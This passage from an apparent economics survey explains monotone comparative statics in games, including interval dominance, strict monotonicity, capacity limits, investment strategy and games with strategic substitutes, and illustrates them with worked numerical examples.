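This matters in games because an expected payoff is a weighted sum. Players who are unsure what others will do, or whose opponents randomize, may therefore have best replies that fall even if every payoff in the sum has the single-crossing property.

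### Ignoring comparisons that do not matter

Suppose a project earns 3 in its first year, loses 4 in its second and earns 5 in its third. The owner decides how many years to run it, and values money a year from now at a fraction d of money today. The total values are:

| Years run | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3.45 |

The more patient owner runs the project for three years instead of one. But single crossing fails, because running it for two years is better than not running it at d = 0.7 but worse at d = 0.9. This comparison doesn't affect the decision, since running it for one year is better than either.

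Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (2009) introduced the interval dominance order, which leaves out such comparisons. It applies the single-crossing requirement to x and a higher x′ only if, at the lower parameter value, x′ is at least as good as every available action between them. Choosing two years fails this test because one year is better.

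Interval dominance is enough for best choices to rise when an action is a single number. They could fail to rise only if the best choice at t were higher than the best choice at t′. Interval dominance applies to that pair because, at t, the higher action is at least as good as everything between the two. Under a mild regularity condition, interval dominance is also necessary for best choices to rise on every interval of available actions. Single crossing is necessary only if the set of available actions may have gaps.

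Quah and Strulovici prove the result about patience for any pattern of gains and losses over time. A lower discount rate never shortens the best running time. Calculus has difficulty with this problem because the total value has a new peak each time the project goes from making money to losing it. For smooth payoffs, their test is that

f_x(x, t′) ≥ α(x)·f_x(x, t)

for some positive function α that never falls as x rises. If the discount rate drops from δ to δ′, the test holds with α(x) = e^((δ−δ′)x).

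The result about patience still holds with an added running cost, as long as the total cost rises with the number of years. If x′ beats every action between x and x′ with the cost included, it also beats them without it, and in each of these comparisons the gain from running longer does not shrink as the owner becomes more patient.

Interval dominance also covers payoffs that rise to a single peak and then fall, if the peak moves up with the parameter. For example, a firm's profit may rise with the size of its plant until the plant can meet all demand, and then fall as unused capacity grows. If demand and the cost of producing each unit both rise, single crossing can fail, but the best plant size still goes up.

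In *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (2019), Joel Sobel keeps supermodularity in a player's own action but replaces increasing differences between players with interval dominance. As in supermodular games, the largest actions that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions form an equilibrium, and so do the smallest.

In one of his examples, player i's payoff is

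α·g(x_i)·(sum of the others' actions) − x_i³

where g rises from 0 to 1 as x_i goes from 0 to 1, falls to −1 at x_i = 3 and then rises again. With three players and α = 15, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 10. Between 1 and 3, higher actions by others make it less attractive to move up, so increasing differences fail. But nobody would pay the extra cost of moving up in order to lower g, so interval dominance still holds.

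Sobel considers this extension small. He had no economic application in which it gave a new insight, and he knew of none in which payoffs are quasi-supermodular without being supermodular. He thinks more of his results on weak dominance. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never earns less and sometimes earns more. In this game, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

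| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (U, L) and (D, R) are equilibria. M weakly dominates D, and once D is deleted, the column player always prefers L, which leaves only (U, L). Sobel shows that, in finite games of this class, the largest and smallest actions that survive such a process are equilibria and do not fall when a parameter rises. When a game has several equilibria, deleting weakly dominated actions can give narrower bounds than deleting only strictly dominated ones.

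### From "does not fall" to "strictly rises"

All of these results allow a choice to stay the same. *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics* (Edlin and Shannon, 1998) gave conditions for a strict increase, using first-order conditions and a stronger version of single crossing stated in derivatives.

Suppose the choice is a single number, the payoff is smooth, and the marginal return f_x strictly increases with t. Let x* be a best choice at t that lies strictly inside the allowed range. The payoff's slope there is zero, so f_x(x*, t) = 0, and f_x(x*, t′) > 0 at any higher t′. At t′, a slightly higher action does better than x*, so x* is no longer a best choice. By the monotone selection theorem, every best choice at t′ is at least as high as x*, so it must be strictly higher.

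If payoffs are not smooth, a player's choice can stay the same even when it is not at a limit and its marginal return strictly increases. In the effort game with a_1 = a_2 = 2 and b = 0.5, suppose player 1 pays an extra 0.5 for each unit of effort above 4. The equilibrium is still (4, 4). If a_1 rises to 2.4, player 1's marginal return to effort at this equilibrium is 0.4 before the charge, which is less than the charge of 0.5. Neither player changes effort until a_1 passes 2.5. At a_1 = 3, the equilibrium is about (4.67, 4.33).

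A strict increase can also spread from player to player. Suppose the equilibrium is unique, payoffs are smooth, and a parameter strictly raises player 1's marginal return. The other players' actions do not fall, so player 1's marginal return at the old action is now strictly positive, and player 1 must do strictly more. Any other player whose action is inside its limits, and whose marginal return strictly increases with player 1's action, must also do strictly more, and the increase continues to spread as long as these conditions hold.

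Edlin and Shannon also cover problems with binding constraints. They apply their results to output decisions, optimal taxes and holdup problems, in which people invest before bargaining over the returns.

### Comparing two regimes

Milgrom and Shannon's theorem covers a range of parameter values, but an analyst often wants to compare just two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy. Amir and Rietzke show that for such a comparison, quasi-supermodularity is necessary only for one problem that lies between the two, and that problem can be hypothetical.

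Let f0, fc and f1 be the payoffs in the lower, middle and upper problems. The middle problem lies between the others if any step up worthwhile under f0 is also worthwhile under fc, and any step up worthwhile under fc is also worthwhile under f1. As before, this must hold for both weak and strict gains. The set of available actions must also not fall from one problem to the next. If fc is quasi-supermodular, the best choices rise from f0 to fc and from fc to f1.

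The proof uses the middle problem, fc. Let x be a best choice under f0 and y a best choice under f1. Then x is at least as good as x∧y under f0, and so under fc. By quasi-supermodularity, x∨y is at least as good as y under fc, and so under f1. Therefore x∨y is a best choice under f1. The same argument with strict gains shows that x∧y is a best choice under f0.

For a tax and a subsidy, the middle problem is to have neither. Suppose a firm chooses output q and research r, each between 0 and 10. Without any policy, it earns

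4q + 2r + 0.5qr − q²/2 − r²/2

so each activity makes the other more profitable. Let emissions be q·r. If the government taxes them at rate s, the firm chooses

q = 4 + (0.5 − s)r and r = 2 + (0.5 − s)q

A subsidy is a tax with a negative rate. The best choices are:

| Policy | Output | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.9 | 3.81 | 0.48 |
| Tax of 0.7 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| No policy | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| Subsidy of 0.1 | 8.13 | 6.88 |

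A tax above 0.5 makes output and research substitutes, so the firm's payoff is no longer quasi-supermodular. Raising the tax from 0.7 to 0.9 increases output slightly, because the firm cuts research so much. But under any tax, the firm chooses no more of either activity than it would without a policy or under any subsidy. This follows from the theorem because the payoff without a policy is quasi-supermodular and emissions rise with both activities.

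Amir and Rietzke also compare a subsidy for research with a tax on emissions that depend only on output. If profit is quasi-supermodular in output and research, output and research are both at least as high under the subsidy. In another application, they give conditions under which a monopolist with several products makes less of each than a planner who maximizes total surplus. They know of no earlier general result on this question.

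Their theorem concerns a single decision-maker, but a similar argument works for games if the middle game is supermodular with a unique equilibrium x^c. Let x⁰ be any equilibrium of the lower game. Each player's action in x⁰ is a best reply in the lower game, so it is no higher than their largest best reply to x⁰ in the middle game. By Tarski's theorem, x⁰ is no higher than x^c. By the same reasoning, any equilibrium of the upper game is at least as high as x^c. The lower and upper games don't have to be supermodular.

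### Doing without lattices

Mixed strategies often do not form a lattice, because two of them may have no greatest lower bound. If an action has two parts, each either 0 or 1, a mixed strategy is a lottery over four combinations. The usual ranking of lotteries is stochastic dominance, under which one lottery is higher than another if its expected value is at least as high for every payoff that rises with the action.

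Che and colleagues give an example of two lotteries with no greatest lower bound. Lottery A gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chances, and lottery B gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. Lottery C, with equal chances of (0, 0) and (1, 0), lies below both A and B, and so does lottery D, with equal chances of (0, 0) and (0, 1). Neither C nor D is above the other, and no lottery higher than either of them lies below both A and B.

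Che and colleagues replace lattices with pseudo lattices, in which two actions may have several minimal upper bounds and maximal lower bounds. Any compact set with a largest and a smallest element qualifies. They prove versions of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem and Tarski's theorem for these sets. When the parameter rises, each old equilibrium has a new one at least as high, and each new equilibrium has an old one at least as low. If the equilibrium is unique before and after the rise, the new one is therefore at least as high as the old.

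For their bounds on mixed equilibria, they return to supermodularity and increasing differences, since ordinal conditions may not survive averaging.

They also give the first general result of this kind for perfect equilibria, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games where players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as those probabilities go to zero. For example, suppose each of two players earns 1 if both choose their high action, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing low is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but it is not perfect, because any chance that the other player will choose high by mistake makes high the better action.

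Perfect equilibria rise with a parameter in the same sense as ordinary equilibria do. In this small game only one of the two equilibria is perfect, so considering only perfect equilibria also settles which equilibrium to compare. But a game may have several perfect equilibria, and Che and colleagues do not settle when one of them is the largest or the smallest.

Their methods also apply to price competition in which the cheapest firm takes the whole market. If a rival charges less than firm 1's cost, any price above the rival's is a best reply for firm 1, because it sells nothing and avoids a loss. If the rival then raises its price above firm 1's cost, firm 1 can profit by undercutting it, so very high prices are no longer best replies. One half of single crossing therefore fails, but the other half is enough to show that, when costs rise, every new equilibrium has prices at least as high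 as those in some old equilibrium.

### Choosing the order after finding the equilibria

A game's description doesn't specify which actions are "higher", so the analyst has to choose an order. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001, published in a journal in 2004) found that most games have strategic complementarities if the analyst may choose any order.

If a game has at least two equilibria, it is easy to construct an order in which best replies rise. One equilibrium goes below all other lists of actions, another goes above them, and the rest are left unranked against one another. Best replies rise in this order because each of the two extreme lists is a best reply to itself. But the result doesn't help predict behaviour, because every possible outcome lies between the smallest and largest equilibria.

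For a game with one equilibrium in which each player always has a single best reply, Echenique shows that a suitable order exists if repeated simultaneous best replies never cycle. In a finite game, one can rank lists of actions by the number of rounds of replies needed to reach the equilibrium, with fewer rounds ranking higher. Each round of replies brings every list one round closer, so with a suitable rule for ties, it preserves the ranking. Conversely, a finite game whose replies cycle has no suitable order.

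By this standard, even some zero-sum games have complementarities. Almost all two-player games with two actions per player and at least one pure equilibrium have them too.

In that order, though, "higher" only means closer to the equilibrium. Suppose two firms with outputs x_1 and x_2 have best replies of 6 − 0.5x_2 and 6 − 0.5x_1. Repeated replies converge to (4, 4), so an order of Echenique's kind exists. But if the 6 in firm 1's best reply becomes 7.5, the equilibrium moves to (6, 3), and firm 2 produces less. To conclude that no player's action falls, the analyst needs best replies to rise in the ordinary order of outputs, but in this example each firm's best reply falls as the other's output rises.

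The analyst therefore has to choose the order to fit the question being asked, before looking for equilibria. If the question is whether people will work more, higher must mean more work, both before and after the parameter changes. Echenique's own examples show how much this restricts the choice. Suppose the equilibrium is e at the old parameter value and e′ at the new one, and the best reply to some other list x is e′ at the old value and e at the new one. Any order in which the parameter raises best replies must then place e above e′, so the equilibrium cannot rise from e to e′ in that order.

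Echenique still regards complementarities as very useful when combined with the rest of a game's structure. An unusual order can also be informative if it has a clear meaning. In the two-firm example, ranking firm 2's outputs from high to low makes both best replies rise, and the theorem correctly predicts that firm 1 produces more and firm 2 less.

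## Capacity: limits on action, costs and prices

More capacity may let a player do more, do the same amount at lower cost, or get more from each unit of effort. These changes affect different parts of the payoffs and can move the equilibrium in different directions.

### A higher limit on action

In the original effort game, each player's best reply is 2 plus half the partner's effort. If player 1's effort has a ceiling, player 1 chooses the lower of that best reply and the ceiling, and player 2 responds as before.

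| Ceiling on player 1 | Equilibrium | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 3.5) | 6.75 | 6.13 |
| 3.5 | (3.5, 3.75) | 7.44 | 7.03 |
| 4 or more | (4, 4) | 8 | 8 |

A higher ceiling raises the set of actions available to player 1, so by Topkis's theorem player 1's best replies cannot fall, and neither can the equilibrium. Player 1 does not want to go above 4, so raising the ceiling past 4 does not change the equilibrium.

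A binding ceiling also stops the feedback between the players. If a_2 rises from 2 to 3 while player 1's effort is at the ceiling of 3, player 2's effort rises by 1, from 3.5 to 4.5. Without the ceiling, player 2's effort would rise by 1.33 and player 1's by 0.67.

Both payoffs in the table rise with the ceiling because each player benefits from the other's effort. Suppose again that efforts are like weapons, and each unit lowers the other player's payoff by 10. Without a ceiling, both players earn −32. With a ceiling of 3 on player 1's effort, player 1 earns −28.25 and player 2 earns −23.88. Player 1 gains from a limit on its own effort alone because player 2 then does less too.

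Players may not fully use a higher limit if changing their actions is costly. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) shows that such costs need not change the direction of the effect. Suppose a single player's payoff meets Milgrom and Shannon's conditions, the adjustment cost meets a monotonicity condition, and the set of available choices rises. Then at least one best choice, if any exists, is no lower than the old choice. For example, if the ceiling of 3 disappears but player 1 incurs a cost of 0.5 for each unit of change from 3, the equilibrium moves from (3, 3.5) to about (3.33, 3.67) instead of (4, 4).

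### A budget shared among activities

Many limits apply to a total, such as the hours in a day or the floor space in a factory. The allocations that satisfy such a limit do not form a sublattice, because taking the larger amount for each use from two feasible allocations can give a sum that exceeds the limit.

For the same reason, a larger budget is not higher than a smaller one in the strong set order. A budget of 4 allows (3, 1) and a budget of 6 allows (1, 5), but their join is (3, 5), which uses 8, more than either budget allows. Quah (2007) developed a theorem for such cases in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*. Quah observed in an earlier version that economists had rarely used the standard theorem on changing constraints, because it doesn't cover common cases such as a rise in a consumer's income.

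A larger budget can reduce an activity, even when the payoff is supermodular. Suppose each unit of activity x earns 2, while activity y earns 15 if the player does at least 5 units of it and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 4, the best choice is four units of x, which earn 8. With a budget of 5, the player switches entirely to y and earns 15. If another player's best reply is 2 plus half of x, that player's action then falls from 4 to 2.

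Quah's additional condition is a form of concavity. To see how it helps, suppose that (3, 1) is a best choice with a budget of 4 and (1, 5) is a best choice with a budget of 6.

1. The pair (1, 3) also uses 4, so f(3, 1) ≥ f(1, 3).
2. Add 2 units of the second activity to each pair, which gives (3, 3) and (1, 5). Both use 6.
3. By supermodularity, the extra units are worth at least as much when the first activity is at 3 as when it is at 1. By concavity in the second activity, they are worth at least as much when they raise it from 1 to 3 as when they raise it from 3 to 5. Both effects favour the first pair.
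4. So f(3, 3) ≥ f(1, 5), and (3, 3) is also a best choice with a budget of 6.

With the larger budget, the player therefore has a best choice in which the first activity does not fall. In the example with a threshold, step 3 fails because the fifth unit of y is worth 15 and the first is worth nothing.

The general definition of a higher set uses the same kind of shift. In *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017), set B is above set A for activity i if, for every a in A and b in B with a_i > b_i, there is a number s between 0 and 1 such that a + v is in B and b − v is in A, where v = s(b − a∧b). Setting s = 1 gives the join and the meet, as in the strong set order. Smaller values of s allow a partial shift that stays within both budgets.

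Activity i does not fall if the payoff is supermodular and is concave when the other activities rise in fixed proportions and activity i stays the same. These conditions allow increasing returns to scale. For example, the payoff x·y satisfies them, although doubling both activities quadruples it.

Barthel and Sabarwal extended the result to payoffs that depend on other players' actions. In one of their examples, a firm uses a single plant to supply two markets. In the first market, rivals' output makes the firm's own output more profitable, perhaps because a larger industry attracts skilled workers. The second market is perfectly competitive. If the cost of supplying the second market rises ever faster with output, the firm's best output in the first market does not fall when plant capacity and rivals' outputs rise together.

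The effort game can be extended in the same way. Suppose player 1 divides a total capacity k between effort x_1 and an outside activity y, which adds 3y − y²/2 to player 1's payoff. Player 2 responds only to x_1. The equilibria are:

| Total capacity k | x_1 | x_2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 7 or more | 4 | 4 | 3 |

More capacity raises all three numbers, but the two activities still compete for a shared budget. If k stays at 3.5 and a_2 rises from 2 to 5.5, player 2's effort rises from 3 to 7 and player 1's from 2 to 3, while the outside activity, y, falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A third player who responded to y would then do less, so the conclusion that no action falls would not extend to the whole game.

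Budgets are also harder to rank when activities are indivisible. Barthel and Sabarwal show that their order can rank budgets for two indivisible goods if the budget rises by a multiple of each price, but it can fail with three goods. Suppose three goods cost 1 each, the first is worth 1, and the other two are worth 3 together but nothing separately. The player buys the first good with a budget of 1, but buys the other two instead with a budget of 2.

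### Cheaper action

Capacity can also lower the cost of acting. In the static version of the arms race in Milgrom and Roberts, each country chooses a stock of weapons x_i and receives

B(x_i − x_j) − C(x_i)

The benefit B is a concave function of the country's lead, and the cost C can have any shape. The cross-derivative of the payoff in the two countries' weapon stocks is −B″, which is never negative because B is concave. A country that has fallen behind therefore gains more from an extra weapon.

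Take B(d) = 2d − d²/2 and C(x_i) = c_i·x_i²/2. The best reply is then

x_i = (2 + x_j)/(1 + c_i)

With c_1 = c_2 = 1, the equilibrium is (2, 2). If country 1's cost parameter falls to 0.5, each extra weapon costs country 1 less, and the equilibrium moves to (3, 2.5). Country 2 also builds more weapons, although its own costs have not changed.

At (2, 2), neither country has a lead and each pays 2 for its weapons, so both payoffs are −2. At (3, 2.5), country 1's payoff is −1.375 and country 2's is −4.25. Country 1 gains 0.625, less than half of the 1.33 it would have gained if country 2 had kept its stock at 2.

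If weapons become cheaper for both countries, both are worse off. When both have the same cost parameter c, each builds 2/c weapons and spends 2/c in total. Halving c from 1 to 0.5 doubles each country's stock and spending from 2 to 4 without changing the lead.

Whether the equilibrium rises or falls depends on the cost of an additional weapon, not the total cost. Suppose country 1's cost changes from x²/2 to x⁴/12. Two weapons now cost 1.33 instead of 2, but the marginal cost at that level rises from 2 to 2.67, so the equilibrium falls from (2, 2) to about (1.84, 1.92). A new technology or a larger factory can therefore make a country's existing arsenal cheaper and still reduce both countries' arsenals.

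### Cheaper output when the action is a price

When firms compete on price, lower costs reduce the players' actions. Suppose two firms sell rival products, and firm i sells 10 − p_i + 0.5p_j units at price p_i. With a cost of c_i per unit, its profit is

(p_i − c_i)(10 − p_i + 0.5p_j)

and its best reply is 5 + c_i/2 + p_j/4. The cross-derivative of profit in p_i and p_j is 0.5, so the prices are complements. The cross-derivative in p_i and c_i is 1, so a higher cost raises the return to a higher price. When each unit costs 2, both firms charge 8.

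| | Both unit costs are 2 | Firm 1's unit cost falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 8 | 7.47 |
| Firm 2's price | 8 | 7.87 |
| Firm 1's sales | 6 | 6.47 |
| Firm 2's sales | 6 | 5.87 |
| Firm 1's profit | 36 | 41.82 |
| Firm 2's profit | 36 | 34.42 |

The theorem gives the direction of the change in prices but not in sales. Firm 1 sells more because its price falls further than its rival's, and firm 2 sells less even though it also cuts its price. An analyst who describes the cost cut as "more capacity" and expects every player to do more would be right about firm 1's output but wrong about firm 2's output and both prices.

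Growth can also bring changes that have opposite effects on a firm's price. Suppose firm 1's unit cost falls from 2 to 1 and the firm also becomes better known, so it sells one more unit at any given prices. The cost cut lowers its best price by 0.5 and the extra demand raises it by 0.5. Both firms still charge 8, while firm 1's sales rise from 6 to 7 and its profit from 36 to 49. The analyst has to know the size of each change to predict whether prices will rise or fall.

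### When capacity makes players respond more strongly

So far, each game has kept a single equilibrium as capacity changed. But capacity can also affect how strongly players respond to one another. Suppose player i's payoff is

(−1 + 0.5x_j)·x_i − x_i²/(2K)

where K is a capacity that both players share, and doubling it halves the cost of any given effort. Effort again ranges from 0 to 10. It is not worthwhile unless the partner's effort is above 2. The best reply is K(−1 + 0.5x_j), or the nearest limit if that number is out of range, so its slope inside the limits is 0.5K.

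| K | Equilibrium efforts (the same for both players) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 and 10 |
| 3 | 0, 6 and 10 |
| 4 | 0, 4 and 10 |

When K rises, the smallest equilibrium stays at 0 and the largest rises from 0 to 10, which is consistent with the theorem on rising equilibria. The middle equilibrium, a tipping point like the one in the search game, falls from 6 to 4 when K rises from 3 to 4.

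Players who start at 0 when K is 1 stay at 0 when K rises to 3, because each player's best reply to zero effort is still zero. But once players have reached 10, they stay there as K falls from 3 to 2.5. If K then falls to 2.4, their best reply to 10 is 9.6, the best reply to that is 9.12, and repeated replies take both players to 0 in ten rounds. Current capacity alone therefore does not predict their effort.

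A second equilibrium takes much more growth in capacity to appear if only one player's capacity rises. If player 2's K stays at 1, player 2's effort never exceeds 4, and a second equilibrium appears only when player 1's K reaches 10. Even when both players have a K of 2.4, which gives a slope of 1.2, the only equilibrium is 0, because one player's highest possible effort is not quite enough to keep the other at that level.

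### Capacity chosen to influence a rival

A firm may choose its capacity before it competes, knowing that its rival will see the choice. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified how being observed by the rival affects how much a firm invests. Their classification depends on whether the investment hurts or helps the rival, and on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

Let k_1 be firm 1's investment, a_1 and a_2 the firms' later actions, and π_2 firm 2's profit. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare derive the effect on firm 2 from its first-order condition, ∂π_2/∂a_2 = 0, which holds at every level of k_1. If k_1 affects firm 2 only through a_1, differentiating gives

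(∂²π_2/∂a_1∂a_2)·(da_1/dk_1) + (∂²π_2/∂a_2²)·(da_2/dk_1) = 0

The second derivative in a_2 is negative at a peak, so firm 2's action moves in the same direction as firm 1's if actions are complements, and in the opposite direction if they are substitutes. Firm 1 takes this response into account when deciding how much to invest. If firm 2 is certain to stay in the market, its response changes firm 1's investment as follows, compared with a case in which firm 2 cannot respond to that investment.

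| | Investment hurts the rival | Investment helps the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | Invest less ("puppy dog") | Invest more ("fat cat") |
| Strategic substitutes | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry") |

In the pricing example, prices are complements and a cost cut by one firm hurts its rival. Suppose firm 1 can pay 0.58 to reduce its unit cost from 2 to 1.9. If firm 2 kept its price at 8, firm 1 would earn an extra 0.60 from sales, so the investment would be profitable. But firm 2 responds by lowering its price slightly, which reduces the gain to 0.56, so firm 1 does better not to invest. An investment in customer loyalty that let firm 1 charge more would have the opposite strategic effect, since firm 2 would raise its price too.

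The advice changes if firm 1 can keep firm 2 out of the market. Firm 1 then wants to reduce the profit firm 2 would make by entering, whether actions are complements or substitutes. If entry costs 35, firm 2 enters when it expects a profit of 36 before paying that cost. Cutting firm 1's unit cost from 2 to 1 lowers that profit to 34.42, so firm 2 stays out.

The classification also assumes that investment does not directly affect the rival's best reply. von Ungern-Sternberg (1999), in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, calls this assumption very restrictive and shows that, without it, the clear distinction between complements and substitutes disappears. Suppose firm 1 advertises and wins one customer from firm 2 at any given prices. Firm 1's best price rises by 0.5 and firm 2's falls by 0.5 before either responds to the other. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 charges 8.4 and firm 2 charges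 7.6, even though prices are still complements. The objection seems important for capacity because expansion often takes customers, workers or suppliers from rivals.

### Limits on how much a firm can sell

In price competition, a factory's capacity limits the firm's sales, which depend on both firms' prices, whereas the earlier ceilings limited the action itself. Francis Edgeworth showed that such capacity limits can leave price competition without a pure-strategy equilibrium. *Subgame perfect Nash equilibrium for dynamic pricing competition with finite planning horizon* (2022) notes in its account of this model that mixed equilibria still exist.

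The standard version has two firms with identical products. The firm with the lower price serves the market up to its capacity, and the other serves the remaining customers. *Existence of equilibria in quantum Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly game* (2010) reviews this version before studying a quantum one. When the firms' combined capacity is less than demand at a price of zero, the only possible pure equilibrium has both firms charging the price at which demand equals that capacity. Over a range of capacities, even that price is not an equilibrium.

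Suppose total demand is 12 − p, production costs nothing, two firms can each sell up to k units, and the customers who value the product most buy first. The market-clearing price is 12 − 2k. If one firm stays at that price, the other can raise its price to p and sell 12 − k − p.

- When k is 3, the market-clearing price is 6 and each firm earns 18. Neither firm gains by charging more, so this is an equilibrium.
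- When k is 5, the market-clearing price is 2 and each firm earns 10. A firm that charges 3.5 instead sells 3.5 units and earns 12.25, so there is no pure equilibrium.

In the second case, if one firm charges 3.5, the other can charge slightly less and sell all 5 of its units. The firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 2.45. At that point, selling 5 units earns no more than going back to 3.5, so the cycle starts again. In this example, no pure equilibrium exists when k is above 4 and below 12. When k is 12 or more, either firm could serve everyone, and both charge zero.

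The theory of supermodular games does not apply here because a firm's best price can fall when its rival's price rises. Firm 1's best price is 3.5 if the rival charges less than 2.45, but if the rival charges slightly more than that, firm 1 does best to undercut it, so its price drops by about 1.

An analyst can still compare prices by studying mixed equilibria directly. When k = 5, both firms randomize over prices between 2.45 and 3.5, all below the price of 6 at k = 3. More capacity for both firms still lowers prices, but this result depends on the details of demand and on who buys first.

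Pure equilibria can return if a firm with little spare capacity gives slower service instead of turning customers away. In *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects* (2019), firms choose capacity and price at the same time. Customers care about the price plus a congestion cost that rises with the number of customers per unit of capacity. The paper proves that this game always has a pure equilibrium, and that at least two firms install some capacity in every one. The firms' profits need not be quasiconcave, so standard existence theorems for quasiconcave payoffs do not apply.

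## 1985 to 2024: games in which best replies fall or change direction

The theorem on rising equilibria does not apply directly when actions are strategic substitutes, as firms' outputs often are, because its proof assumes that every best reply rises. Since 1985, researchers have worked out which parts of the conclusion still hold and which assumptions must replace complementarity.

### Reversing one player's order

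With two players, reversing the sign of one player's action turns substitutes into complements. In the earlier example of two firms, if z_2 = −x_2, firm 1's best reply of 6 − 0.5x_2 becomes 6 + 0.5z_2, and firm 2's best choice of z_2 is −6 + 0.5x_1. Each best reply now rises with the other firm's action, so increasing a parameter that raises only firm 1's return to output leads firm 1 to produce no less and firm 2 no more.

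The device may not work for a parameter that helps both firms. A subsidy for firm 2 raises the return to x_2 and therefore lowers the return to z_2. Subsidizing both firms thus encourages one action in the reversed game and discourages the other, so the theorem does not determine how either action changes.

It also fails when three players' actions are all substitutes for one another. Whichever way the analyst orders each player's actions, at least two players' actions are ordered in the same direction and remain substitutes. The direction of the effect can then depend on how strongly the players respond. Suppose firm 1 produces one more unit, whatever the others do. Firm 3 responds only to firm 1 and cuts its output by 0.8 units. Firm 2 cuts 0.1 units for each unit that firm 1 adds, but adds 0.5 units for each unit that firm 3 cuts. Firm 2 therefore produces 0.3 units more. If it cut 0.5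 units instead of 0.1 for each unit that firm 1 adds, it would produce 0.1 units less.

### Weighing the direct effect against the indirect one

In *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, Roy and Sabarwal (2010) asked when a parameter that encourages every player to choose a higher action raises every player's equilibrium action. They could not use the largest and smallest equilibria, because a game of strategic substitutes with several equilibria has neither. If one equilibrium lay above another, each player's best reply to the higher one would be no higher than their best reply to the lower one. But each player's equilibrium action is their best reply, so the higher equilibrium would be no higher than the lower one, which is a contradiction.

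They start instead from an old equilibrium x*, raise the parameter and work out two rounds of simultaneous replies:

1. Let y be the list of best replies to x* under the new parameter. No action in y is lower than in x*, because the parameter does not lower best replies. The rise from x* to y is the direct effect.
2. Let w be the list of best replies to y. The players now face higher actions, so w is no higher than y. The fall from y to w is the indirect effect.
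3. Suppose w is still at least as high as x*. Take any list between x* and y. The best replies to it are no higher than the replies to x*, which are y, and no lower than the replies to y, which are w. So they also lie between x* and y.
4. If best replies are continuous and the actions between x* and y form a convex set, some list in that range is its own best reply. This is a new equilibrium at least as high as x*.

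Continuity matters more here than in the proof from Tarski's theorem, because a falling best reply can jump down past the diagonal without touching it.

Their leading example is a subsidy of t per unit that two firms share unequally. Suppose the price is 16 − x_1 − x_2, each unit costs 4 to make, and firm 1 receives a share s of the subsidy. The best replies are

x_1 = 6 + st/2 − x_2/2 and x_2 = 6 + (1 − s)t/2 − x_1/2

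Substituting one into the other gives

x_1 = 4 + (3s − 1)t/3 and x_2 = 4 + (2 − 3s)t/3

Firm 1's output rises with t if s is above 1/3, and firm 2's rises if s is below 2/3. Both rise only if firm 1's share lies between these limits. With a subsidy of 3, the outputs are:

| Firm 1's share | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3/5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
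| 2/3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |

The subsidy raises total output from 8 to 9 however the firms divide that output, so the split matters only to a regulator who wants both firms to produce more.

The two rounds of replies lead to the same limits. The direct effect on firm 1 is st/2. Firm 2's first reply rises by (1 − s)t/2, and firm 1 cuts back by half of that, so the indirect effect is (1 − s)t/4. The direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect when s is at least 1/3. At shares of 3/5 and 2/5, the first round gives (4.9, 4.6) and the second gives (4.6, 4.15), which is still above (4, 4).

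For smooth payoffs and small changes in t, Roy and Sabarwal turn this into a test on derivatives. Write f_it for the cross-derivative of player i's payoff in the player's own action and t. Every action rises if, for each player i,

f_it + Σ f_in·(−f_nt/f_nn) > 0, summing over all other players n.

The first term is the direct effect. In each term of the sum, the bracket is how far player n's best reply moves, and f_in is how much that discourages player i.

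They apply the test to two players who divide their wealth between a shared fishery and outside investments. A policy that cuts both outside returns by the same percentage makes both players invest more in the fishery, as long as neither outside return is more than twice the other. In another example, three players compete in a tournament where each player's effort is their chance of success and those who succeed share a reward. The sum in the test is proportional to the chance that both other players fail, so a larger reward raises everyone's effort unless someone is certain to succeed.

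The test can fail even when every action rises. Suppose N identical firms face the same demand as before and all receive the full subsidy. The direct effect is 1 and each rival contributes −1/2, so the total is 1 − (N − 1)/2, which is negative for four or more firms. Yet each firm produces (12 + t)/(N + 1), which rises with t for any N. The test overstates the indirect effect because it counts each rival's initial expansion in full, although the rivals also cut back in response to one another.

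One weak conclusion still holds without any such test, and Roy and Sabarwal credit it to work by Villas-Boas in 1997. If a change lowers nobody's best reply, it cannot lead to an equilibrium in which someone does less and nobody does more. Anyone doing less would face actions no higher than before, and the change would not have lowered their best reply to those actions, so they would have no reason to cut back.

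### Games that mix complements and substitutes

*Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes* (Monaco and Sabarwal, 2012) studies games in which some players' best replies rise with the others' actions while other players' best replies fall. For example, police may patrol more when there is more theft, while thieves steal less when there are more patrols.

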